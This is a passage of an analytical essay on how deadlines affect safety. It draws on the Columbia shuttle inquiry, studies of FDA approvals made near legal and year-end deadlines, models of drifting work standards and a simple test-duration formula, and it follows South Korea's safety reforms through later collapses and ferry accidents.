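Before Columbia was lost, the International Space Station was over budget, and NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the station's American core, on 19 February 2004. That required ten missions in less than 16 months. Headquarters gave managers a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the deadline artificial and wrote that the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation". Managers dismissed doubts about the date, which NASA could not have met if it had grounded the shuttle over foam loss.

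While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers trying to work out what the foam had done wanted the military to photograph the wing. Engineers and managers made three separate requests by different routes, and none succeeded. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, ended an approach to the Defense Department after she could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the images. The engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the pictures they needed to show it. The board recognised this as the same reversed burden of proof that engineers had faced in the Challenger call.

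Ham had also looked up the reasoning that had cleared the tank to fly after the October strike. She wrote in an email that the "rationale was lousy then and still is." She did not order the pictures, apparently because she believed that foam could not do serious harm and that nobody could repair the wing in orbit. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had found the damage early in the flight.

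The Columbia board's report applies Vaughan's theory of normalization of deviance to the foam, but this is not independent support for the theory. She largely wrote the chapter that applies it, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

### Good engineers and no bribes

Neither shuttle inquiry found the most obvious causes of the Korean disasters. Nobody bribed officials, as happened at Sampoong, and Thiokol's engineers understood the joint better than anyone. Sampoong's structural engineer had no chance to object to the restaurants before they opened, whereas Boisjoly warned about the joint before the Challenger launch, in writing and by telephone, and was overruled.

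NASA's detailed records did not prevent the losses. The Sewol's crew left the cargo boxes on the checklist blank, whereas NASA measured the O-ring burns to a thousandth of an inch, reviewed them and filed its reasons for flying. The procedures even made the risk look smaller, because a signed waiver seemed to show that someone had dealt with it. In 2003, engineers' requests for images of Columbia failed partly because they had not come through the proper channel.

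Like the Sewol's safety manager, Thiokol depended on the people it might have to refuse. It had to certify its own booster for NASA, its customer, so it had a reason to agree when NASA wanted to fly.

### What NASA changed

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly the shuttle for 32 months. The commission had asked for a flight rate that matched NASA's resources and for a central office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. The flight-rate reform had a lasting effect. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* projected a maximum of 14 flights a year, and the shuttle flew 87 missions in the 14 years before Columbia was lost, about six a year.

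But schedule pressure also depends on resources and deadlines. Over the decade before Columbia, the shuttle budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power, and NASA cut the workforce and handed some safety oversight to contractors. It also tied the shuttle's timetable to the station's, so every late launch delayed construction in orbit. Six flights a year could therefore strain the programme much as nine had in 1985.

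NASA carried out the second reform only partly. It created the safety office at headquarters, but each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that by 2003 the "silent safety program" of 1986 had returned.

The board therefore proposed an independent technical authority, a group of engineers funded separately by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule. Only this group could grant waivers, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. Under such a rule, Mulloy could not have lifted his own launch constraint, and the managers of 2002 could not have reclassified the foam strike. The board also wanted headquarters to control and separately fund the shuttle's safety staff. It asked NASA to match the flight schedule to its resources and to check regularly what risks a deadline was adding.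 It also recommended photographing every shuttle in orbit, so that engineers would not have to justify a request for images.

The results were mixed. In 2005 seven members of the outside group that monitored NASA's progress complained that unrealistic launch dates had again influenced the engineering. On the first flight after Columbia, that July, another large piece of foam broke off but missed the shuttle, and NASA stopped flying for a year. Before the next launch, in July 2006, both the chief engineer and the head of safety declined to recommend flying because of the remaining foam. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the two officials did not appeal.

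That decision differed from the one in 1986 because the person at the top knew about the objection and took responsibility for rejecting it. It also showed that the new authority could advise against a launch but could not stop one. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew and retired in 2011. That record cannot show whether the reforms worked, because the shuttle had also flown 87 times without a loss after Challenger.

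## Measured effects of deadlines on safety

The night before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers missed the link between cold weather and O-ring damage because they compared only the flights with damage. Disaster inquiries have the same gap in their data because they examine only the buildings and ships that failed.

An inquiry into collapsed buildings can't show how much hurry raises the risk of collapse, because it doesn't measure how often builders rushed the buildings that are still standing. Suppose investigators find signs of hurry behind eight in ten collapses. If builders also rushed eight in ten of the buildings still standing, hurry made no difference. If they rushed only four in ten of those, hurry multiplied the odds of collapse by six, since the odds that a building was rushed are 8 to 2 among those that collapsed and 4 to 6 among those still standing.

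Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who learn how an episode ended judge that ending more likely than people who have to guess do, and mostly don't notice the effect. Anyone who reads the Seongsu repair log today knows which entries mattered, but the officials who received them presumably also had reports about structures that never fell.

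Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pointed out that workers hardly ever follow written rules to the letter, because whoever writes a rule has one task in mind and the worker is juggling several. Civil servants can go on strike by obeying every rule. An investigator who works backwards from an accident will therefore almost always find a broken rule, but might have found the same rule broken in a firm that never had an accident.

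Better evidence comes from fields where many similar decisions have deadlines and someone records each outcome. Drug regulation is the best example, although reviewing a drug is very different from constructing a building.

### Drugs approved just before a legal deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits on new drug reviews in the two decades before 1992. After patients' groups and drug companies complained that it was slow, Congress had companies pay fees so the FDA could hire reviewers. In return, the FDA had to decide nine applications in ten within a fixed time. The limit for ordinary drugs was 12 months, which Congress cut to 10 in 1997. The limit for priority drugs, those that promised a real advance on existing treatments, was six months.

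In 2008, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the first study of the deadline's effect on safety, by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, challenged the finding in the journal that summer. Carpenter's team corrected its data but kept its conclusion.

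*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the work over a longer period and first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Before the deadlines existed, approvals did not cluster at any of the later cut-off points. Afterwards, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in its sixth month as in its fourth, and the rate fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. For ordinary drugs, the peak came at month 12, then moved to month 10 when Congress shortened the limit. The nature of the drugs cannot explain a peak that moves with the law, so the deadline changed when the FDA decided.

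It is harder to show that the deadline made the decisions worse. The study followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with the rest.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved near the deadline, compared with other drugs |
|---|---|
| New boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning | 3.27 times |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times |
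| Maker stops selling one or more dosage forms | 1.54 times (could be chance) |

These figures are ratios of odds, although Carpenter and colleagues describe them as differences in probability. When an event is fairly common, a ratio of odds is noticeably larger than the ratio of probabilities. If 10 per cent of other drugs eventually got a boxed warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean that about 27 per cent of near-deadline drugs did. That rate is 2.7 times as high, which is still a large effect.

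Drugs approved near the deadline might have more safety problems because difficult drugs take longer to review. The study adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of drugs the FDA had already approved for the same disease, and the company's experience. It also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before the deadlines existed, and the results were similar. But these adjustments cannot capture everything a reviewer might have found worrying in a particular file.

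A separate study of 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 gives some support to both sides. According to HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics*, near-deadline approvals had a rate of later safety events, such as new warnings and withdrawals, 1.9 times that of other approvals. But *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by the same researchers, reports that drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate. Speed alone therefore did not predict harm. Short reviews may often mean that the drugs were easy to judge, in which case the harm comes from running out of time on hard ones.

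The FDA's side produced its own study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings…* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). It used an internal FDA database of 219 new drugs and found no link between the timing of the review and later boxed warnings or withdrawals. The team, which included Nardinelli and Lanthier, who had signed the 2008 reply, suggests that reviewers could not have predicted these problems from the data they had, so more time would not have helped.

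Only 11 of the 219 drugs were withdrawn, though, which is too few to rule out a serious effect. If half the drugs had come up against the deadline and this doubled their risk of withdrawal, we would expect about seven withdrawals among them and four among the rest, and chance alone often produces a split that uneven. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* warns that withdrawals are also a poor measure because they are rare and depend on more than a drug's safety. Boxed warnings are a better measure, and Schick and colleagues had 30 of them.

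On balance, the evidence suggests that deadlines do affect safety, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Drugs approved in the last weeks before a deadline had perhaps twice as many later safety problems. Carpenter and colleagues offer a plausible reason, which is that a missed deadline is visible at once and put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk, while a poor decision may stay hidden for years. In the study of 222 drugs, the first safety event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

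Besides deciding whether to approve a drug, the FDA settles the dose, the warnings on the label and the plan for managing known risks, much of it at the end of the review. Carpenter and colleagues looked at the meetings of the FDA's outside advisers and concluded that the deadline may leave less time for these last discussions. The approval of Sampoong's restaurants, four days before the store opened, is a rough parallel.

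### Approvals before the end of the year

Deadlines not set by law seem to have similar effects. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from European countries, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected if regulators spread their decisions evenly over the year.

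American approvals also rose at the end of each month and in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in Asian countries rose in the week before Lunar New Year. Neither holiday had that effect where people don't celebrate it. This is good evidence that reviewers hurry to finish pending work before a break, because no legal target falls on those dates. A yearly quota would have produced a peak in September, when the FDA's accounting year ends. The evidence from outside the United States is a little weaker, because those figures record when a drug was registered or launched, and some of the December peak may come from companies' sales plans.

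Drugs approved in December later had about 20 per cent more reports of harmful effects than those approved in other months, in both the United States and the European Union. Drugs approved in the last ten days of any month also had more reports. The December pattern was stronger when the month was busier. In the United States, when December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher than usual, each drug approved that month had about 10 per cent more reports.

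Reports are an imperfect measure, because a safe drug with ten million users may generate more of them than a dangerous one with ten thousand. Allowing for market size in the American data did not change the result. Cohen and colleagues also found that drugs approved in December were not more novel, which would have made them harder to judge.

The researchers then tested whether companies with risky drugs aimed for a December decision by applying ten months earlier, or six for priority drugs. Drugs with a legal deadline in December had no more reports than others, while drugs the FDA actually approved in December had more. However, when the researchers compare only drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, the American December result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the European result passes it easily.

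Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews in the United States and Europe cause at least 1,400 deaths a year. They multiply 77 December approvals by 1,200 reports for a typical drug, take 20 per cent of that as the excess, and count the 7.6 per cent of reports that involve a death. This assumes the drug caused every reported death, although many of the patients were already seriously ill. They also leave out any benefit to patients who got a useful drug sooner, and say they cannot tell whether the rush did more harm than good overall. The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, and their other scenarios range up to 9,000 deaths.

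The study's approvals data include South Korea, where the three disasters happened, but the study has no reports of harm from Asia. It therefore shows that South Korean officials hurry before a deadline, but it cannot show that the hurry made their decisions worse.

Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies. A regulator could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous eleven months, or it could put year-end approvals in a "holding-tank" and review each one again in January. The January review would be a hold point, because the drug could not go on sale until somebody without a deadline had checked it. Both remedies are only proposals, so there is no record of whether either would work.

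### Building sites

The evidence from construction is weaker than the drug data. *Effects of Schedule Pressure on Construction Performance* (Madhav Nepal, Moonseo Park and Bosik Son, 2006) reports a survey of people who worked on building sites. The survey linked heavy deadline pressure with doing work out of order, producing defects, cutting corners and losing motivation. These effects closely match what happened at Sampoong, where crews built from unfinished drawings and later cut holes in finished floors. But respondents may have blamed deadlines for mistakes that had other causes, and the survey did not compare defect counts on hurried and unhurried sites.

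In 2014, SangUk Han and colleagues used records from a construction site to model how pressure and accidents affected each other over time. Delays and rework were the main influences on accidents there. Rework matters because a crew that hurries makes mistakes, and redoing the work puts it further behind and increases the pressure to hurry. The study covered only one site, however, and the accidents were injuries to workers, which are far more common than collapses and may have different causes.

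### How a lower standard becomes the normal one

*Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (2001), by Rogelio Oliva and John Sterman, gives the clearest account of how pressure causes lasting damage. They studied a lending centre at a large British retail bank through interviews, observation and the centre's own records, and fitted a mathematical model to what they found.

When more customers applied than the staff could handle, employees worked longer hours and spent less time on each application. In the short run, this cleared the backlog. But employees judged how long an application should take partly by how long recent ones had taken, so their standard fell towards the hurried pace and did not recover when the load eased.

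A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose staff think an application deserves 60 minutes, but under pressure they spend 10 per cent less time than their standard. Every three months, the standard moves halfway towards the time they spend. It falls to 57 minutes after one quarter, about 54 after two and about 49 after a year. If the pressure then disappears, the staff spend 49 minutes on each application and feel they are doing the job properly.

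Managers can make the problem worse without meaning to. If each application takes less time, the centre seems to need fewer people, so managers hire fewer. In the next busy period, the smaller staff cut their time per application again. A bank may not notice for a long time, because customers who get a careless loan decision rarely complain that staff spent too little time on it.

This loop resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, but too much work is enough to start it, even without any sign of danger. It also fits the Korean ferry inspectors, whose numbers fell as passenger traffic grew. One of them stopped counting cargo after complaints about the delay.

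A lending centre is a weak basis for claims about ships, because its losses were in revenue and service quality. The loop still suggests which remedies to try. If the standard adjusts to recent practice, telling people to be careful will do little. Managers would have to set the time for a check in writing and hire enough staff for every check to take that long, even in months when staff work faster.

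### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Four years before the bank study, Rasmussen described a similar drift in whole organisations under competitive pressure. He pictured the possible ways of working as an area with three edges. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first edge, staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third.

Managers look for savings to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both push the work towards the third edge. People also keep trying small changes, which would move the work about at random without these two pushes. Safety campaigns push the work back. The firm also keeps a margin for error between its everyday limits and the third edge, but it may not know exactly where that edge is. *Going Solid*, a paper about hospitals, uses the same model to describe what happens after a hospital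 removes its spare capacity. Once every bed is full, a delay in one ward can stop work in another.

Rasmussen's example was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. His diagram of the accident shows that a shipyard added equipment to the ship, lorry firms routinely overloaded their vehicles, and managers let too many passengers on board, all of which made the ship less stable. Other managers had moved the ship to a route with a different berth and put its crew under time pressure. Each of them made a sensible saving in their own department, but nobody was responsible for checking the combined effect. Almost all of these factors have a counterpart in the Sewol case.

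The theory's weakness is that it can explain too much, since any ship that sinks has drifted over the edge and any ship still afloat hasn't reached it yet. Rasmussen's diagram has no scale, so it can't show how close a particular firm is to the edge. A computer model can reproduce the drift, but that only shows that the theory is internally consistent.

Testing the theory would require measuring a safety margin over time, before any accident. It predicts that the margin shrinks when money or staff get tighter and stops shrinking when those constraints ease. It would count against the theory if margins stayed steady in firms under growing pressure, if they shrank just as fast in firms under no pressure, or if firms that had accidents had been no closer to their limits than similar firms that didn't.

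The cases in the earlier sections only partly support the drift theory. NASA accepted slightly worse O-ring damage every year or two, as the theory predicts. The Sewol fits less well, because it was already over its cargo limit on every trip with recorded cargo in its first year of service, although the company may have drifted earlier with its other ship. At Seongsu the loads grew gradually, but because Seoul had more traffic, not because anyone was saving money on the bridge. Drift may be one route to disaster, but it does not explain a company that ignores a limit from the first day.

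### How much a shorter test misses

None of these studies shows how much a given amount of time improves safety, but a simple formula gives a rough idea. If a test has the same chance of finding a particular fault on every day it runs, the chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average number of days the test takes to find it.

If faults of a given kind take an average of 10 days of testing to find, 30 days of testing finds 95 per cent of them and 5 days finds 39 per cent. In a product with 20 such faults, the longer test misses about one on average and the shorter test misses about twelve.

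| Days of testing | T = 10 days | T = 5 days | T = 1.7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 10 | 63% | 86% | more than 99% |
| 30 | 95% | more than 99% | almost 100% |

Cutting a test from 30 days to 25 loses only about 3 percentage points, while cutting it from 10 days to 5 loses 24. Someone who shortens a long test a little at a time will therefore see almost no harm from the early cuts, and may conclude that the next one is safe too.

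Better tools can make up for lost time, because the number of faults found depends only on t divided by T. A team that shortens its test from 30 days to 5 finds just as many faults if its tools work six times as fast. OpenAI defended its shorter testing on these grounds, saying that automation had made it more efficient. More staff can have the same effect. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, partly funded by drug companies' fees, so a ten-month review under the deadline may have involved more work than a longer review did before the deadline existed.

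Some tests will miss a fault however long they run, because they measure the wrong thing. Checking the Sewol's stability through binoculars, for example, would never have detected its missing ballast. A test that ends the day before release also leaves no time to fix any faults it reveals.

Faster tools also rarely speed up everything. Suppose half the faults are quick to find, with T at 10 days, and half are slow, with T at 60 days, perhaps because a person has to try many unusual uses before one goes wrong. Thirty days of testing finds 95 per cent of the quick faults and 39 per cent of the slow ones. Now the team cuts the test to 5 days and buys tools that find quick faults six times as fast but do nothing for slow ones. The new test still finds 95 per cent of the quick faults but only 8 per cent of the slow ones, and a manager who checks only the quick faults would not notice the drop.

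## Korean safety reforms and what happened afterwards

South Korea changed its safety laws after each of the three disasters, so its later accidents are a test of the remedies. The main law on existing structures, the Special Act on the Safety Control of Public Structures, came between the Seongsu and Sampoong collapses. Kim Yong-nam, a structural engineer who traced the legislation in the profession's journal in 2003, dates it to 5 January 1995. Chung's ten-year review of the Sampoong collapse gives May 1996, but that cannot be right, because the official contents list from the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport (1999) records an amendment to the Act on 30 December 1995. The Act was therefore less than six months old when the Sampoong store fell.

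| Date | Change | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 1995 | Special Act | Experts regularly inspect large structures |
| 18 July 1995 | Disaster Management Act | Officials plan for man-made disasters as well as storms |
| 30 December 1995 | New building decree | Someone qualified signs for the strength of crowded buildings |
| 2014–15 | Ferry reforms | Ferry inspectors no longer work for the shipping industry |
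| 27 January 2022 | Serious Accidents Punishment Act | Executives answer for deaths |

The Special Act requires managers of large structures to have them inspected. Inspections range from quick visual checks to closer inspections and an in-depth diagnosis, in which engineers work out how much load the structure can still bear and whether it should stay in use. Inspectors grade the structure from A to E, and a poor grade brings the next diagnosis forward. Only a new state corporation could diagnose bridges with spans of 50 metres or more. More than 200 private firms competed to diagnose smaller bridges, and the body that managed a bridge chose and paid the firm. Delegating inspections this way created much the same conflict of interest as on the ferries.

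The Disaster Management Act followed 19 days after the Sampoong collapse, according to 김 (2017), the head of a disaster prevention association. It dealt mainly with responding to accidents rather than preventing them. Its successor, a broader framework act of 2004, was in force when the Sewol sank and the rescue failed.

### The 2 per cent survey

In the mid-1990s the government inspected buildings across the country. UNC Charlotte reports that 14 per cent of high-rises were unsafe and needed rebuilding, 84 per cent needed repairs and only 2 per cent met the standards. The Korea Herald also gives the 2 per cent figure, but applies it to all buildings and dates the survey to after the Seongsu collapse, not after Sampoong as UNC Charlotte does. If the newspaper is right, officials may have known before Sampoong collapsed how bad Korean buildings were.

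Neither account explains what the inspectors measured. The 84 per cent could include buildings with anything from a cracked parapet to a failing column, and a standard that 98 buildings in 100 fail does not help an official decide which to close first. The figure is good evidence of public alarm but much weaker evidence about the buildings' strength.

The inspections also found severe faults in the Dangsan Railway Bridge, which carried a Seoul metro line over the Han River. The government did not decide to demolish and replace it until December 1995, a year after the inspection and some months after Sampoong. The bridge collapsed during the demolition. Inspection may have prevented a third disaster, but the collapse does not prove that the bridge would have failed under a train, because a half-dismantled bridge is weaker than a whole one.

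### The inspection that lasted four years

The Special Act originally required an in-depth diagnosis before a major structure opened and another every five years. A diagnosis before opening works as a hold point, and one at Seongsu would have given engineers a chance to find the bad welds before the bridge carried traffic. In 1999 the National Assembly removed the pre-opening diagnosis. It also delayed the start of the five-year cycle until a structure was ten years old, and let managers skip the next diagnosis if they thought the structure was in good condition.

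The same reform doubled the period in which builders were liable for defects, from five years to ten. That was an improvement, but the change also saved managers money, and 방 (2002) objected to it in *The Relationship between Testing Period and Structural Safety*. The first diagnosis could now come as late as a structure's fifteenth year, and the Seongsu Bridge was fifteen years old when it collapsed.

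방 collected the diagnosis reports on 176 long-span bridges to see whether the early inspection had been worthwhile. The reports listed 716 defects that needed repair, 345 of them in the main structure rather than in the bearings and expansion joints.

| Age at diagnosis | Bridges | Defects in the main structure | Defects per bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 81 | 143 | 1.8 |
| 6–11 years | 38 | 68 | 1.8 |
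| 12–20 years | 35 | 71 | 2.0 |
| 21–60 years | 22 | 63 | 2.9 |

방 concludes that most defects already exist when builders finish a bridge, and that a later first diagnosis only delays finding them. The table is consistent with this, but each row covers different bridges, so it doesn't show individual defects persisting. The types of defect are stronger evidence. Of 67 cases of badly fastened bolts, 29 were in bridges no more than five years old, compared with only one of 19 cases of cracked steel. Bad bolts come from careless construction, while cracks usually develop after years of traffic. Early and late diagnoses therefore catch different faults, and the 1999 amendment dropped the early diagnosis.

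The figures also show that the Act had not ended bad construction, since many of the youngest bridges were built after 1995. They cannot show whether construction had improved, because no similar reports exist from before the Act.

Part of the early check later returned under a separate law on construction technology, which by 2014 required an initial inspection of large structures, according to Moon Myung Kuk and colleagues (2014), engineers at the state expressway corporation. They also regretted that Koreans discussed inspection seriously only after a major accident.

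Nobody has properly measured whether the Special Act prevents collapses. In a paper on the Act's effects, Jung Suk-hyun and colleagues at the state safety agency acknowledged that there had been no methodical analysis of them in its first twenty years. According to *A Study on the Improvement Program of Bridge Safety Management* (2018), bridge accidents large and small continued after inspections became compulsory. That alone does not count against the Act, because the country also had many more bridges, and older ones. Seoul had 19 bridges over the Han River in 1994 and 31 by 2023.

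### Jeongja and the smaller structures

The law's coverage was a more obvious weakness than its timetable. It did not cover structures too small for its two classes, and Jung In-su, of a state construction institute, warned in 2014 that there was too little money and staff to look after them. Structures in the second class were covered but received lighter checks, mostly of the exterior.

In April 2023 part of the Jeongja Bridge in Seongnam, south of Seoul, collapsed, killing one person and injuring another. The bridge was 30 years old and in the second class. The state investigation found that nobody had repaired it properly. Haste played no part, because the managers, as at Seongsu, had had years to fix the fault.

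That July, the government decided to require an in-depth diagnosis for structures of every class once they were 30 years old. The Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to the Enforcement Decree of the Special Act* describes a further change that took effect on 4 December 2025. A second-class structure with either of the two worst grades must now have an in-depth diagnosis, and its manager must finish the repairs within three years. The current decree, from the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport (2026), also has a third class. The repair deadline may matter more than the extra inspections, because Seoul's officials had photographs of the Seongsu bridge's decaying steel months before it fell, but nothing obliged them to act by a particular date.

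### Who signs for a building's strength

Before the end of 1995, Korean rules required a licensed structural engineer to do the calculations only for buildings of at least 16 storeys or with spans of at least 30 metres. Sampoong, with five storeys above ground and columns 10.8 metres apart, would have been well below both thresholds.

The decree of 30 December 1995 extended the rule to buildings that hold large crowds and required the person who checked the structure to sign the drawings. But it also allowed anyone the ministry considered as able as a licensed engineer to do the work. Kim Yong-nam points out that most building designers met that description, so an architect haggling with an engineer could now say that the engineer was not really necessary. Kim concludes that, as a result, no building in Korea legally needed a licensed structural engineer any more. Kim compares the reform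 to a teacher punishing the whole class because one pupil misbehaved.

Ten years after the collapse, Chung still doubted that much had changed. Engineers could now stamp certain drawings, but they only reviewed them, whereas engineers in Germany, Japan and Singapore produce the drawings and take responsibility for them. Korean engineers were still legally the architects' assistants. Owners could also put an engineer from any field in charge of maintaining a large building, although a heating engineer might not recognise the cracks that come before a punching failure.

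Kim, like Chung, belongs to the profession that would gain from such changes, but their complaint is specific enough to test. If it is correct, mistakes will keep occurring between the engineer's calculation and the drawing used on site.

The rules for site supervision had also changed. From 1994 private firms supplied a "responsible supervisor" for large public projects, replacing officials like those who had overlooked Seongsu's welds. The structural engineers' journal reported in December 2002 that the interior ministry had checked 15 building sites around Seoul that autumn and found violations at 14. Some sites had no responsible supervisor, and at others the supervisor had left. Elsewhere, the steel bars had too little concrete over them or were not spaced as the drawings specified. Fifteen sites is a small sample, and some of the 66 violations were for missing helmets, but the faults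 with the steel bars resembled those at Sampoong.

### The Geomdan car park, 2023

Late on the evening of 29 April 2023, part of an underground car park collapsed at an unfinished apartment complex in Geomdan, a new town in Incheon. The site was empty, so no one was hurt. The client was the Korea Land and Housing Corporation (LH), the state's housing builder, and the main contractor was GS Engineering & Construction, one of the country's largest.

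The car park's roof was a flat slab, like Sampoong's floors. If engineers think the columns might punch through a slab, they can add shear reinforcement, which is short, upright steel bars in the slab around each column. A punching crack slopes through the concrete, and the bars cross it and hold the two sides together.

The land ministry's investigators reported in July 2023 that all 32 columns they considered needed these bars, but the drawings left them out at 15. The supervisors approved the drawings anyway. The builders then left out more. Of the eight columns the investigators could examine, four lacked the bars shown on the drawings.

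Two other faults reduced the safety margin further. Concrete from the collapsed area had a strength of about 17 megapascals, but the design called for 24. Punching resistance rises roughly with the square root of concrete strength, so the weaker concrete alone would reduce the slab's resistance by about 16 per cent (√(17/24) ≈ 0.84). Landscapers had also piled up to 2.1 metres of soil on the roof, which was designed for 1.1. A cubic metre of soil weighs about 1.8 tonnes. If the slab was half a metre thick and weighed 1.2 tonnes per square metre, the extra soil raised the total load from about 3.2 to 5 tonnes per square metre, an increase of more than half. The extra soil was about five times as heavy as the extra load that the restaurants put on Sampoong's fifth floor.

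The investigators did not name a deadline as a cause. Flat slabs save money and time because crews don't have to build beams, and LH had adopted them for its car parks partly to cut costs. But installing the upright bars takes little time compared with building a car park. Leaving them off the drawings looks like an error that nobody caught, which fits Chung's complaint.

GS promised to demolish and rebuild the whole complex of about 1,700 homes. LH then examined its other flat-slab car parks, and on 31 July the government announced that 15 of 91 lacked some of the bars. Residents had already moved into some of these complexes. In August LH admitted that its staff had left five more off the list because they judged the omissions minor, and that some complexes had not been inspected. When the state audit board reported a year later, the count had reached 23 out of 102.

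This audit, unlike the disaster inquiries, examined structures that were still standing. More than a fifth of the car parks had the same kind of fault as Geomdan but had not collapsed. Missing bars seldom caused a collapse by themselves, just as Seongsu's bad welds held for fifteen years. A builder who judged only by collapses would have concluded that the bars were unnecessary.

The ministry also checked about 430 privately built complexes and reported that none lacked the bars. If those checks were as thorough as the ones on LH's car parks, the problem lay more in how LH, a state client, commissioned and supervised its work than in Korean construction generally. Many of the firms that designed and supervised LH's projects employed its retired staff, a practice similar to the parachute appointments that had weakened ferry inspection. This does not prove that any particular firm approved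 a bad drawing as a favour.

### Gwangju and Anseong

Two other collapses killed workers during construction. On 11 January 2022, 16 storeys of an unfinished apartment tower in the south-western city of Gwangju came down one after another, killing six. Investigators found that the builder, HDC Hyundai Development, had changed how it formed the top floor without a structural review. The change roughly doubled the load on the floor below, where crews had already removed the temporary props. Much of the concrete was also too weak, and the supervisors had not stopped any of this.

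Crews can reuse props elsewhere if they remove them early, so the removal may be a sign of hurry. Some workers told reporters that crews had poured concrete too fast in the cold, but the company denied that the project was behind schedule. The official findings cover the unreviewed change and the missing props, but do not establish whether the work was rushed.

On 25 February 2025 the deck of an expressway bridge under construction at Anseong, south of Seoul, fell and killed four workers. A crew was moving a launching machine backwards over girders it had just placed, though the machine was certified as safe only for moving forwards. The ministry's inquiry found that a subcontractor had removed 72 of the 120 screw jacks that kept the girders from tipping before the girders were joined together, and that the main contractor had not noticed. Here too the inquiry blamed an unauthorised shortcut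 and poor supervision, and did not trace the shortcut to a deadline.

### Ferries after the Sewol

After 2014 the government moved the ferry safety managers from the shipping association to a state ship safety corporation, as You and Park record. The corporation does not sell insurance to shipowners, so it has no commercial reason to reprimand a manager who delays a sailing. Ferry companies also had to check passengers' identity documents, issue electronic tickets, and weigh vehicles and freight before loading.

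Weighing lorries at the port addresses the false cargo figures in the Sewol case, because a crew cannot easily make up a lorry's weight by telephone after sailing if the port has already printed it on a ticket. But weighing would not have shown that the Sewol was short of ballast.

The National Assembly also narrowed the loophole for retired officials by barring them from jobs at bodies that inspect safety and lengthening the ban from two years to three. An ethics committee can still grant exceptions, and the LH case suggests such appointments continued in construction.

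The most dramatic reform, dissolving the Coast Guard, lasted less than three years. The government moved the agency's staff to a new Ministry of Public Safety and Security in November 2014, then restored the Coast Guard as a separate agency in July 2017. The officers who had hesitated beside the sinking Sewol needed training and clear authority, and moving them to a new ministry did not in itself provide either.

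A later accident gives a rough test of the other changes. In November 2025 the ferry Queen Jenuvia 2, sailing from Jeju with 267 people, ran onto an uninhabited islet off the south-west coast. Rescuers brought everyone off. The evacuation went far better than in 2014, although it was easier because the ship stayed upright on the rocks. The watchkeeping was no better than in 2014. The first mate had been looking at his phone, the captain was away from the bridge, and the traffic controllers on shore had not noticed that the ship was off course.

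You and Park mainly complain that the government never seriously discussed the ferry monopolies and did nothing systematic to give passengers more influence over safety. Private pressure had also failed, as banks, including the state-owned Korea Development Bank, had lent to the Sewol's owner on good terms despite its many accidents. You and Park's complaint is stronger about lenders and insurers than about competition. The government subsidised 26 of the 85 single-company routes because they served remote islands, and a route that cannot support one ferry without a subsidy will not attract a competitor.

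### Punishing executives

The Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect on 27 January 2022, 16 days after the Gwangju collapse. If someone dies because the people running a business failed to set up proper safety arrangements, those people face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to a billion won. Prosecutors can charge an executive who never visited the site, whereas Sampoong's owner went to prison for negligence over a building he had altered himself.

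The Act also covers the public. In the English text from KLRI, the state's legislation research institute, the public places it protects include structures under the Special Act, but not apartment buildings. The Act would therefore protect the workers building a block like Geomdan's, but not the residents of the completed block.

The evidence that the Act saved lives in its first four years is weak. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives the number of workplace deaths in the first nine months of each year.

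| Year | Deaths, January–September |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 |
| 2023 | 459 |
| 2024 | 443 |
| 2025 | 457 |
| 2026 | 366 |

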